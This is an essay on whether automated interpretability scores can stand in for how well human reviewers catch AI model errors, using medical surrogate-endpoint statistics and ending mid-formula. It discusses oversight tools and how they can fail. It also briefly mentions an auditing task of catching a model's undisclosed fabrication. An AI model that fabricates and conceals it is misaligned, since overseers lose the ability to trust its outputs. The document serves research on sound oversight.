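# When automated interpretability scores can stand in for human oversight outcomes

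## Explanation scores, human oversight and the idea of a surrogate

Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs. The explanations range from highlighted words in a question to sentences about a network's internal state. People often want them for oversight, because those who use or audit a model need to notice when it makes a mistake or misbehaves. A good explanation ought to help, but researchers rarely check whether it does. They usually rate explanations with an explanation score, a number that a computer calculates without human participants. The oversight outcome is how well people who have the explanation catch a model's errors or misbehaviour, counting both catches and false alarms. This outcome is what matters for oversight, and it is unclear when a better score brings a better outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,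 2026) is a survey of the field built around a broader version of this question, whether understanding how models work makes them any safer.

A reviewer might check a language model's answers, most of them right and a few wrong, before anyone relies on them. Beside each answer is an explanation, produced by a method with a high automated score. We can't tell from the score alone whether the explanations help the reviewer catch more of the wrong answers. An explanation can be accurate but unrelated to the mistake, or too technical for the reviewer to use. It can also reassure the reviewer into passing an answer that would have looked odd on its own.

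Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, gives a hypothetical medical example. A general practitioner doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks for the reason. The explanation is that the system linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group for which the assumption fails, and so finds the error. Barez judges an explanation by whether it lets the expert see that something is wrong, and warns that a system tuned for accurate prediction might produce explanations that sound correct without helping anyone catch errors. In this example, the doctor needed both the explanation and knowledge of the patient to find the error, and a score that rates only the explanation does not measure that knowledge.

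### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the credit for the model's output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If an analyst asks which English word accounts for "noir", the attribution method should point to "black". But a language model generates each word from both the input and the words it has already written, so the analyst could also include "Le chien est" among the candidates for credit, and those words then receive much of it. Across 120 trivia questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit and the question 25%. A reviewer who didn't know which words had been included in the calculation could easily conclude that the source text hardly mattered.

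An early experiment with feature attribution measured something close to an oversight outcome. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As a result, the classifier learned to detect snow. In the experiment, 27 graduate students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the parts of each image that had driven the prediction. After they saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The result is encouraging, but the students saw only a bad classifier, so an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would have lowered trust just as well. Still, the rise in mentions of snow suggests that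 they did learn what was wrong.

Another kind of explanation is a written description of a part of the model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts one of these lists into a much longer list, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the original from it. Each position in the longer list is called a feature. (In feature attribution, a "feature" is a piece of the input.) Researchers hope that each SAE feature stands for one concept. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the web page for a public set of SAEs, describes how the phrase "I like cats" activates a feature for words related to cats.

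SAE features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to do this. For each feature, the model received 40 short passages that activate it and wrote a description. One feature responded to phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and the model described it as covering words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. A language model then received the description, without the feature's activity, and picked out which passages activate the feature. The description's score measures how well the model did this. In the reviewer's case, the explanation beside an answer might be a list of the features that were most active while the model wrote it, each with such a description.

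Activation-reading tools describe a model's internal activity. SAEs do this with a list of features, while newer tools describe the activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the models being read played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without stating it. Asked about the activations, the oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, so a reviewer would still get a wrong reading most of the time on that task.

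A natural-language autoencoder explains an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of a language model at the AI company Anthropic. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the text scores. When they gave the company's Claude model the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the text for the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme in the next line. To check this text, they rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted it back into an activation and pushed the model in that direction. The couplet's ending changed to match about half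 the time.

The same reading also contained a quoted phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that invented details are common enough that its researchers read the texts for themes instead of single claims and try to confirm them by other methods. They can check a quotation against the prompt, but claims about the model's reasoning, which a reviewer would most want to rely on, are harder to check.

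### Tests with people and tests without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts methods for evaluating explanations into three levels, according to whether people take part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. In the running case, the reviewers who do the job check the answers they would normally check, and the experimenter counts the errors they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the experimenter should compare the explanations with ones written by people, since people can already help their colleagues.

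Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. Participants without special training might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and an input and predict the model's answer. Such studies cost less and can include many more participants, but their tasks are less like a reviewer's, because someone can correctly predict a model's wrong answer without noticing that it is wrong.

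Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for quality and measures that. Every explanation score belongs at this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or the property. For instance, if experiments have shown that sparsity helps people, a researcher can claim progress by making a model sparser. They say it may also suit immature methods, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They leave open which proxies fit which real applications. They suggest filling in a large grid, with tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance on the real task in each cell, but concede that every cell would be expensive.

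Scores are appealing largely because studies with people take time and money, usually need an ethics board's approval, and often require experts who are hard to recruit. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of academic literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they could identify 128, or 0.7%, that tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, because their search found human studies only if the title or abstract contained certain phrases. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. But some of the 128 studies had just two or three experts as participants, and many asked only whether people found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse one. Studies that counted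 how many errors people caught must be rarer than either figure.

The other reason is scale. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that researchers who inspect features by hand usually stop at around a hundred. At one minute per feature, inspecting 262,144 features would take one person about 4,400 hours, or two years of full-time work. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five language models, and some of those SAEs have a million features. Paulo and colleagues estimated that a language model could describe a million features for $200. So language models now both write the descriptions and grade them, which Kim and colleagues consider self-referential because the process uses no outside standard.

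The argument from scale is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody can grade every description by hand, but an oversight study needs only a sample of answers, some reviewers with the explanations and some without. Scale becomes a problem when there are many methods to compare. For selected layers of each model, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs in up to four sizes and three degrees of sparsity, and each combination could yield different explanations. Nobody is going to run a separate trial with reviewers for every combination.

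### A score as a surrogate

Medicine has long faced the same difficulty. The outcome that matters to patients, the true endpoint, can take years to appear, so a trial may instead measure a surrogate endpoint that is quicker or cheaper to obtain. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives the example of blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke. Many trials, with a range of drugs, have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, so a new drug's effect on blood pressure can now stand in for its effect on strokes. Between 2010 and 2012, the agency approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate. In the reviewer's case, the explanation method corresponds to the drug, the explanation score to the surrogate, and the oversight outcome to the true endpoint.

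Explanation scores are weaker surrogates than blood pressure in one respect. Unlike blood pressure, which is measured in the patient who may have the stroke, an explanation score measures only the explanation, and a computer can calculate the score before any reviewer reads the explanation. The oversight outcome also depends on how people read, misread or ignore explanations.

How much evidence a score needs depends on its use, and debugging a method needs the least. If a developer changes a prompt and the scores of the resulting descriptions drop sharply, something has probably broken, whether or not the scores have any bearing on reviewers. Paulo and colleagues propose similar uses, such as filtering out bad descriptions and tuning the settings of the process. For these uses, a score only has to respond to the defects the developer cares about, but it can fail to do even that. Kim and colleagues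 describe two features that divide mathematical terms between them for no discernible reason. Each looks coherent in isolation, so a test that rates one feature at a time misses the fault.

A team with twenty methods and the budget to test three of them on reviewers can use a score to choose the three, if the score ranks methods better than chance. The team will find out in the trial if a method it chose is bad, but it won't find out that a good method scored low unless it also tests a few low scorers.

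Replacing the human test altogether is the most demanding use of a score, because no later step would reveal an error. It requires studies that measured both the score and the oversight outcome, and found that methods which raise the score also raise the outcome (the formal criteria come from medical statistics). There are already signs that a score can improve while the outcome gets worse. Natural-language autoencoders are trained to improve a reconstruction score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this score kept rising with more training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested these tools on auditing tasks, such as catching a fabrication that a model had not disclosed. Performance on every test improved early in training, but extended training could make it worse on some of them. A team that kept the version with the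 best reconstruction score might therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

The FDA's grades for surrogates roughly match these uses. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a validated one has both the rationale and the data. The middle grade matches only loosely, because a reasonably likely surrogate can support a drug's accelerated approval, which lets patients take it while further evidence is collected, whereas a shortlisted explanation method has only been selected for a trial.

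Earlier work has also called for validating explanation scores against people. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) pointed out that researchers usually assume higher-scoring explanations benefit users more, which no one had established. They studied systems that answer a question and select sentences from Wikipedia to support the answer. The automated scores compare the selected sentences with ones that human annotators had already marked. They had 75 crowdworkers, five per system, rate explanations from ten real systems and five artificial ones on usefulness and consistency, among other things. Most of the correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5.

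That is weak support for the scores, and each system's figures come from only five raters. The evidence is also based on ratings, and people can be wrong about what helps them. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. So a score might track such ratings closely and still fail to predict how many wrong answers the reviewer catches.

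## How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

### Two drugs that improved the surrogate

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. This kind of irregular rhythm is associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of cardiac death, and cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them, and the FDA approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic rhythms. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took these drugs, although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths.

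The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. Researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to a drug or a placebo, so they had good reason to expect the surrogate to improve in patients who received a drug. In one part of the trial, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 on placebo, and the investigators stopped this part early. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular rhythms, which killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on placebo. The investigators couldn't explain why drugs that suppressed extra beats led to more of these deaths.

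Bevacizumab (Avastin), a cancer drug that blocks a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels, failed differently. It improved the surrogate, but patients didn't live measurably longer. *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Miller, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reports the E2100 trial, which randomly assigned 722 patients to chemotherapy with or without bevacizumab. The main endpoint was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which doctors judge largely from scans. The median doubled, from 5.9 months without bevacizumab to 11.8 months with it. Median overall survival was 25.2 months without bevacizumab and 26.7 months with it, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

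The FDA's outside advisers questioned the value of slower progression without longer survival or fewer symptoms, and voted 5 to 4 against approving bevacizumab for breast cancer. The agency approved it anyway in February 2008, on condition that its maker, Genentech, confirm the benefit in two more trials. In those trials, the drug delayed progression by a median of only 0.9 to 2.9 months (Pazdur, 2010, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*). Survival did not improve significantly in any of four breast cancer trials, and the drug's side effects killed around 1% of patients. The agency withdrew the approval in November 2011.

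Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, suspected that the original result was high by chance, because the agency's estimate came from an interim analysis. That may explain part of the disappointment. But in their final analysis, Miller and colleagues found that bevacizumab cut the rate of progression by 40%, and the cuts in later trials weren't much smaller, at 31% to 38%. By that measure the effect on the surrogate mostly held up, but there was no sign that it carried over to survival.

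The agency also received many testimonials from patients and families who were sure the drug had worked. Pazdur answered that patients took the drug with chemotherapy, so nobody could isolate its effect outside a controlled trial. A reviewer who is sure an explanation helped is in much the same position, because they don't know which errors they would have found without it.

The evidence for progression-free survival as a surrogate for survival is stronger in some cancers than in others. *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer* analyzed ten trials with 1,744 patients and found that the treatments' effects on progression-free survival accounted for 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In breast cancer, *Evaluation of tumor response, disease control, progression-free survival, and time to progression* (2008) pooled 3,953 patients from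 11 trials and could not establish any of those four endpoints as a good surrogate for survival.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the colorectal result weakened in a later analysis of 22 trials and 16,762 patients, which put the figure at 46%. In the early trials, patients had few other drugs available once their cancer progressed. Better options later may have weakened the link by making survival depend more on what happened after progression. A score validated on reviewers who had only the explanation to go on could similarly lose its value once reviewers can also search the web or ask a second model.

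### Four causal routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and describe four ways a treatment's effect on a correlate can fail to match its effect on the outcome.

A surrogate may correlate with the outcome without affecting it, because something else drives both. For example, an arithmetic slip may be easy to explain and easy to spot, while a subtle reasoning error may be hard to explain and hard to spot. Explanations of caught errors would then tend to score higher even if no reviewer read them, and raising the scores would not help reviewers catch more errors.

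A disease can also affect the outcome through several paths, while the treatment acts only on the path that includes the surrogate. Similarly, reviewers catch some errors by reading the explanation and others by checking the answer against what they already know. A better explanation method might help only with the first kind, so anyone who credited every caught error to the explanation would overestimate the method's benefit.

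Sometimes a treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets give the example of interferon gamma, a drug for children with an immune disorder that leaves their white cells unable to kill bacteria. Researchers expected the drug to restore this ability, and first planned a trial too short to measure much else. They then lengthened the trial to count serious infections, which fell by 70% even though laboratory measures of bacterial killing showed no detectable change. They would have discarded an effective drug after the short trial. Similarly, an explanation method might help because it is brief or because it puts the most doubtful step first, and a score that rates only accuracy would miss both advantages.

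Fleming and DeMets think the most plausible explanation for a surrogate's failure is usually that the treatment has unintended effects unrelated to the disease process. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a trial of sodium fluoride for osteoporosis, bone density in the lower spine rose by 35%, but patients on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo, because the drug had made their bones denser but more brittle. Similarly, a fluent explanation of a model's reasoning may lead people to check the model less.

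Fleming and DeMets admit they can only speculate about which route explains which failure, since nobody fully understands the diseases or the drugs. Researchers who study explanations may find this easier, because they can record how long reviewers spend on an answer and whether reviewers open the source it cites.

### A higher score and fewer errors caught

A numerical example shows how far a side effect can mislead. Suppose an automated check passes half of the old tool's explanations and fails the rest. Reviewers catch 70% of errors when the explanation passes and 40% when it fails, so they catch 55% overall (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40).

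A new tool produces explanations that pass 80% of the time. If the old catch rates still applied, reviewers would catch 64% of errors (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40). But the new explanations make reviewers less careful, so the catch rate falls from 70% to 55% when the explanation passes and from 40% to 25% when it fails. Reviewers then catch 49% of errors (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25).

| | Old tool | New tool, predicted | New tool, actual |
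|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that pass | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors caught when the explanation passes | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Errors caught when it fails | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Errors caught overall | 55% | 64% | 49% |

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The new tool improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet it makes the outcome worse. The higher pass rate raises the share of errors that reviewers catch by 9 percentage points, but the loss of care lowers it by 15, for a net drop of 6 points. Even if every one of the new tool's explanations passed, reviewers would catch 55% of errors, the same as with the old tool.

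Someone who studied either tool on its own would see nothing wrong, because with each tool reviewers catch 30 points more when the explanation passes. Pooling equal numbers of errors from both tools doesn't reveal the problem: reviewers catch 61% of errors with passing explanations and 36% with failing ones. Only a comparison of the two tools' overall catch rates reveals the loss. (The example leaves out false alarms, which a real oversight outcome would also count.)

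A stronger correlation would not help either. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows this by plotting the surrogate against the true endpoint, with a separate line for each treatment group. Even if every patient falls exactly on their group's line, a treatment can lower the surrogate and raise the true endpoint when the lines differ. In the paper's example, the two lines are parallel and 15 points apart.

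The lines can also differ because the same surrogate result can include different kinds of cases. The paper cites a trial in which men who took the drug finasteride had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but a larger share of their cancers were dangerous, high-grade ones, so a count of cancers could mislead about deaths. An automated check has the same weakness if it passes both explanations that point to the error and explanations that are accurate about something irrelevant. A new tool could raise the pass rate by producing more of the irrelevant explanations, and reviewers would then catch fewer errors per passed explanation even if they were just as careful.

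### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate. He wanted a surrogate for which a test of "no treatment effect on the surrogate" would also be a valid test of "no treatment effect on the true endpoint", as Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*. To apply this to explanations, let Z be the explanation method that a reviewer receives (0 for the old tool, 1 for the new), S the score (here, pass or fail) and T whether the reviewer catches the error. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list four criteria, which come out as follows:

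- The method affects the score: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The method affects how many errors reviewers catch: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The score predicts whether they catch an error: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- Once the score is known, the method makes no further difference: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In the worked example, the new tool raises the pass rate from 50% to 80% but lowers the catch rate from 55% to 49%, even though reviewers catch more errors when an explanation passes. The condition P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S) fails because the catch rate depends on the tool even when the score is the same. Among explanations that pass, reviewers catch 70% of errors with the old tool and 55% with the new one. On the graph, the two lines would have to coincide for the condition to hold.

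It is also the hardest condition to verify, because it requires evidence that a difference is zero. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. In *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) name low statistical power as a main reason why single trials struggle to validate a surrogate. If a new tool lowered the catch rate for passing explanations from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 errors with passing explanations for each tool, each reviewed independently, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Few studies of explanations are likely to include nearly that many.

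Another drawback of the criteria is that they require the tools to differ in how many errors reviewers catch. A trial of two equally useful explanation methods cannot satisfy them, even if the methods' scores were also equal and so correctly indicated no difference.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture all of a treatment's effect, so statisticians next tried to measure how much a surrogate captures. The calculation uses two regressions. One estimates β, the total effect of the explanation method on catches. The other adds the score as a predictor and estimates β′, the effect of the method that remains when the score is held fixed. The proportion explained is

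PE = (β − β′) / β = 1 − β′/β.

If the method helps reviewers only by raising the score, β′ is zero and the proportion is 1. If the score captures none of the benefit, β′ equals β and the proportion is 0.

In the worked example, the total effect is −6 points and the effect at a fixed score is −15 points. The proportion explained is 1 − 15/6, or −150%, which can't be read as a proportion. This happens because the effect through the score (+9 points) and the effect outside it (−15 points) have opposite signs. If reviewers had lost 9 points from reduced care instead of 15, the total effect would have been zero and the formula would have divided by zero. The measure therefore breaks down when the two effects oppose each other, which is also when a surrogate is most dangerous.

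A subtler difficulty, which also affects Prentice's criteria, is that researchers can assign the tools at random but not the scores, so the answers on which each tool fails may differ. The old tool fails on half of the answers. The new one fails on only a fifth, which are probably the hardest to explain and may contain the hardest errors. A lower catch rate among the new tool's failures could reflect harder errors instead of less careful reviewers. Researchers can try to separate these explanations with methods from causal inference, but Buyse and colleagues point out that these methods need untestable assumptions, such as that no unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

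### Principal stratification

Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, avoids comparing different kinds of cases. It groups patients by the values their surrogate would take under each treatment, instead of by the value it did take. Let S(0) and S(1) be the scores that the old and new tools' explanations of the same answer would receive, and T(0) and T(1) whether the reviewer would catch the error with each. The score is a principal surrogate if, for every value s,

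P(T(1) = 1 | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(T(0) = 1 | S(0) = S(1) = s).

Where switching tools doesn't change the score, it shouldn't change the catch rate either. In the worked example, suppose that the new tool's explanation passes wherever the old tool's did, and that catch rates depend only on the tool and whether the explanation passes. The answers then fall into three groups.

| Result of the automated check | Share of answers | Caught with old tool | Caught with new tool |
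|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with both tools | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| Fails with both tools | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Passes only with the new tool | 30% | 40% | 55% |

The shares give the same totals as before, 55% and 49%. For 70% of the answers, the score stays the same but the catch rate drops by 15 points, so the score is not a principal surrogate. The new tool helps with the other 30%, but not enough to make up for the loss.

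In medicine, doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to. Each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so doctors never learn what the patient's blood pressure would have been on the other. Weir and Taylor note that this makes the quantities hard to estimate, and the available solutions rely on further assumptions or modelling.

Explanation scores largely avoid this problem, which may be the one respect in which they are easier to validate than blood pressure readings. A computer can generate and score both tools' explanations for the same answer before any reviewer sees either one, so researchers can group the answers by score and then randomly assign the tools within each group. They still can't observe both T(0) and T(1) for the same reviewer seeing the same error for the first time, but random assignment lets them estimate the average of each.

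The test can expose a side effect, but it doesn't establish how much the outcome improves for a given rise in the score. Frangakis and Rubin also required that a surrogate predict the outcome well in a future study where only the surrogate is available, and passing the test with one pair of tools gives little assurance that the score will do so for the next pair. In *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints*, Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013) reviewed 88 methodological papers and concluded that causal approaches such as this one may be the most appropriate in theory. They found that methods combining many trials had the advantage in practice, mainly because they are easier to compute and interpret.

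### Association across trials

Someone who wants to rely on a score needs to know whether explanation methods that raise it more also help reviewers more. Fleming and DeMets describe an equivalent check of the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, in a review of 16 AIDS trials. Treatment delayed AIDS or death in eight trials, and the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of those. It also improved significantly in six of the eight trials where treatment brought no such benefit. An improved count was therefore almost no help in telling whether a treatment had delayed AIDS or death.

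Trial-level R² expresses this kind of association as a number. For each trial i, researchers estimate αᵢ, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and βᵢ, its effect on the true endpoint. They then fit a line through the pairs:

βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + eᵢ, with R² = 1 − Var(eᵢ)/Var(βᵢ).

An R² of 1 means the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, and an R² of 0 means it has no predictive value. The intercept a should be zero for a good surrogate, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate also has no effect on the outcome. If new explanation tools generally made reviewers less careful, the intercept would be negative.

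With explanations, each pair of numbers would come from a whole experiment comparing two explanation methods, or one method with no explanation. An experiment with thousands of reviewed answers can give a precise estimate of the individual-level association between an explanation's score and whether the reviewer caught the error, but it provides only one point for fitting the line across trials.

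The two associations can differ greatly. Buyse and colleagues give the example of patients who receive drugs before breast cancer surgery. Some have a pathological complete response, meaning that a pathologist finds no remaining tumour in the tissue removed. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had relapses and similar events at 44% of the rate of the others. Yet the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so a drug's effect on complete responses was a poor predictor of its effect on these later events.

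One reason for such a gap is confounding, which could produce a strong association between automated scores and reviewers' catch rates even if the explanations had no effect. Suppose that half of a model's errors are easy and half are hard. The automated check passes 90% of explanations for the easy errors and 10% for the hard ones. Reviewers catch 80% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, and the explanations don't affect these rates. Reviewers will still catch 75% of errors whose explanation passes and 35% of the rest, a wider gap than in the paradox example. A new method whose explanations always passed would leave the overall catch rate at 55%.

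Side effects of the treatment are another reason, as in the paradox. Arguably the most important reason, according to Buyse and colleagues, is that doctors see the surrogate and act on it. When a tumour hasn't disappeared, they may give more aggressive treatment after surgery. Patients on the weaker drug then receive more of this extra treatment, and survival in the two groups becomes similar, even if the surrogate is causally perfect. An oversight team would create the same pattern if it sent every answer with a low-scoring explanation to a second reviewer. The worse method would trigger more second reviews, and the final catch rates would converge. Anyone validating the score without a record of the second reviews would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

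Trial-level R² has the drawback that trials are scarce and the estimates therefore uncertain. In early breast cancer of the HER2-positive type, Buyse and colleagues found that the time patients remain free of disease is a good surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.85. This took eight trials and 21,480 patients, and the confidence interval still ran from 0.67 to 1. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care counts a validation as highly reliable only if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.72, so one of the better surrogates in cancer medicine falls just short. (Small, noisy experiments also distort the estimate itself, which matters for the design of a validation study.)

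A high R² also applies only to treatments like those in the trials that produced it. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and similar events. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* contrasts them with hormone replacement therapy, which also lowered cholesterol but increased cardiac events in a randomised trial. Similarly, an explanation score that predicted catches across a dozen feature-attribution methods might not predict them for a natural-language autoencoder, because highlighted words and fluent sentences could easily have different effects on how carefully people check.

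### The surrogate threshold effect

A developer can't tell from R² whether a particular improvement in the score is large enough. R² also has no natural cut-off, since it never reaches 1 in practice and any lower value leaves some uncertainty that a larger new trial can't remove. Burzykowski and Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect in 2006 to deal with this. Sofeu and Rondeau define it as the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a nonzero effect on the true endpoint.

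The calculation starts from the line fitted across past trials. For a new method that changes the score by α, the line gives an expected change in catches, E(β | α), with a standard deviation SD(β | α). The threshold is the α at which the lower end of the 95% prediction interval reaches zero:

E(β | α) − 1.96 × SD(β | α) = 0.

Suppose that in past experiments the catch rate rose 3 points for each 10-point rise in the pass rate, and that the standard deviation for a new experiment is 4 points. (In reality, the standard deviation would grow as α moved away from the past values.) The threshold is then 1.96 × 4 / 0.3, or about 26 points. A tool that raises the pass rate by 20 points would have an expected benefit of 6 points in the catch rate, but the interval would include zero, so the team couldn't rule out that reviewers gain nothing or do worse.

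This measure is useful because it turns a statistical association into a target for developers. It can also show when a surrogate is useless. The old tool in the worked example passes half the time, so a replacement can raise the pass rate by at most 50 points. If the standard deviation were 8 points instead of 4, the threshold would be 52 points, and no score could justify a confident prediction.

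But the threshold assumes that the next method resembles the earlier ones. In the worked example, the new tool raises the pass rate by 30 points, which is above the threshold of 26. The predicted gain is 9 points, with an interval from about 1 to 17, but the true result is a loss of 6. If none of the earlier tools had made reviewers less careful, the data could not have revealed this risk. Clearing the threshold also predicts only that the benefit will be above zero, so a method can clear it and still help too little to be worth using.

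### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

Regulators often have to decide before such evidence exists. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, so that patients with serious illnesses could receive promising drugs sooner. If a drug qualifies through a "reasonably likely" surrogate, its maker must run confirmatory trials. If the surrogate is validated, the FDA can grant regular approval without waiting for the outcome itself.

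*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, a study of drug approvals in Europe, compares these categories with a ranking of evidence by Ciani and colleagues. The lowest level is biological plausibility, where researchers understand the disease well enough to expect the surrogate to be linked to the outcome. The middle level, which corresponds roughly to "reasonably likely", requires a consistent association between the two in observational studies. The highest level, for validated surrogates, requires randomised trials in which changes in the surrogate came with matching changes in the outcome.

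Most explanation scores are probably still at the level of plausibility, supported only by the reasonable argument that a description which predicts when a feature is active should help someone who relies on it. The correlations that Schuff and colleagues measured don't raise a score to the middle level, because they concern ratings and not caught errors.

Drug regulators don't always apply medicine's own standards for surrogates. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 FDA authorisations of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019 that relied on surrogates. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of them, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%. More than half of the authorisations went through the regular process, without the special conditions of accelerated approval. Relying on surrogates may also make treatments look more effective than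 they are. In a comparison of 185 trials, those with surrogate endpoints reported effects 28% to 48% larger on average than those that measured outcomes important to patients.

The FDA accepts pathological complete response, an endpoint in the middle category, as a basis for accelerated approval in breast cancer despite the R² of 0.03, but it requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous but clinically tenable. The provisional approval of bevacizumab lasted almost four years, until confirmatory trials led the agency to reverse it. Without those trials, the doubled progression-free survival in E2100 might have remained the main evidence about the drug.

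No regulator imposes a comparable duty on a team that adopts an explanation method because of its score, so the team would have to commit to testing the method with reviewers later. It could also collect evidence while using the method. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, advise researchers whose main endpoint is a surrogate to consider measuring the outcome that matters as a secondary endpoint. Such a trial is often too small or too short to establish whether the treatment improves that outcome, but its estimates of the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome add to the data that researchers can later use to validate the surrogate.

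## How explanation scores are computed and what they miss

Explanation scores for written descriptions of features usually test whether someone who has only the description could predict when the feature is active. Scores for feature attribution usually test whether the highlighted part of an input affects the model's output, or whether it covers the object that a human annotator labelled. In every case, a language model or a short program does the checking.

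### Scores for written descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. A neuron is one of the units that make up a network, and like an SAE feature it is active on some text and inactive on the rest. GPT-4 saw passages that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short description. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the description and some test passages without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations:

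r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

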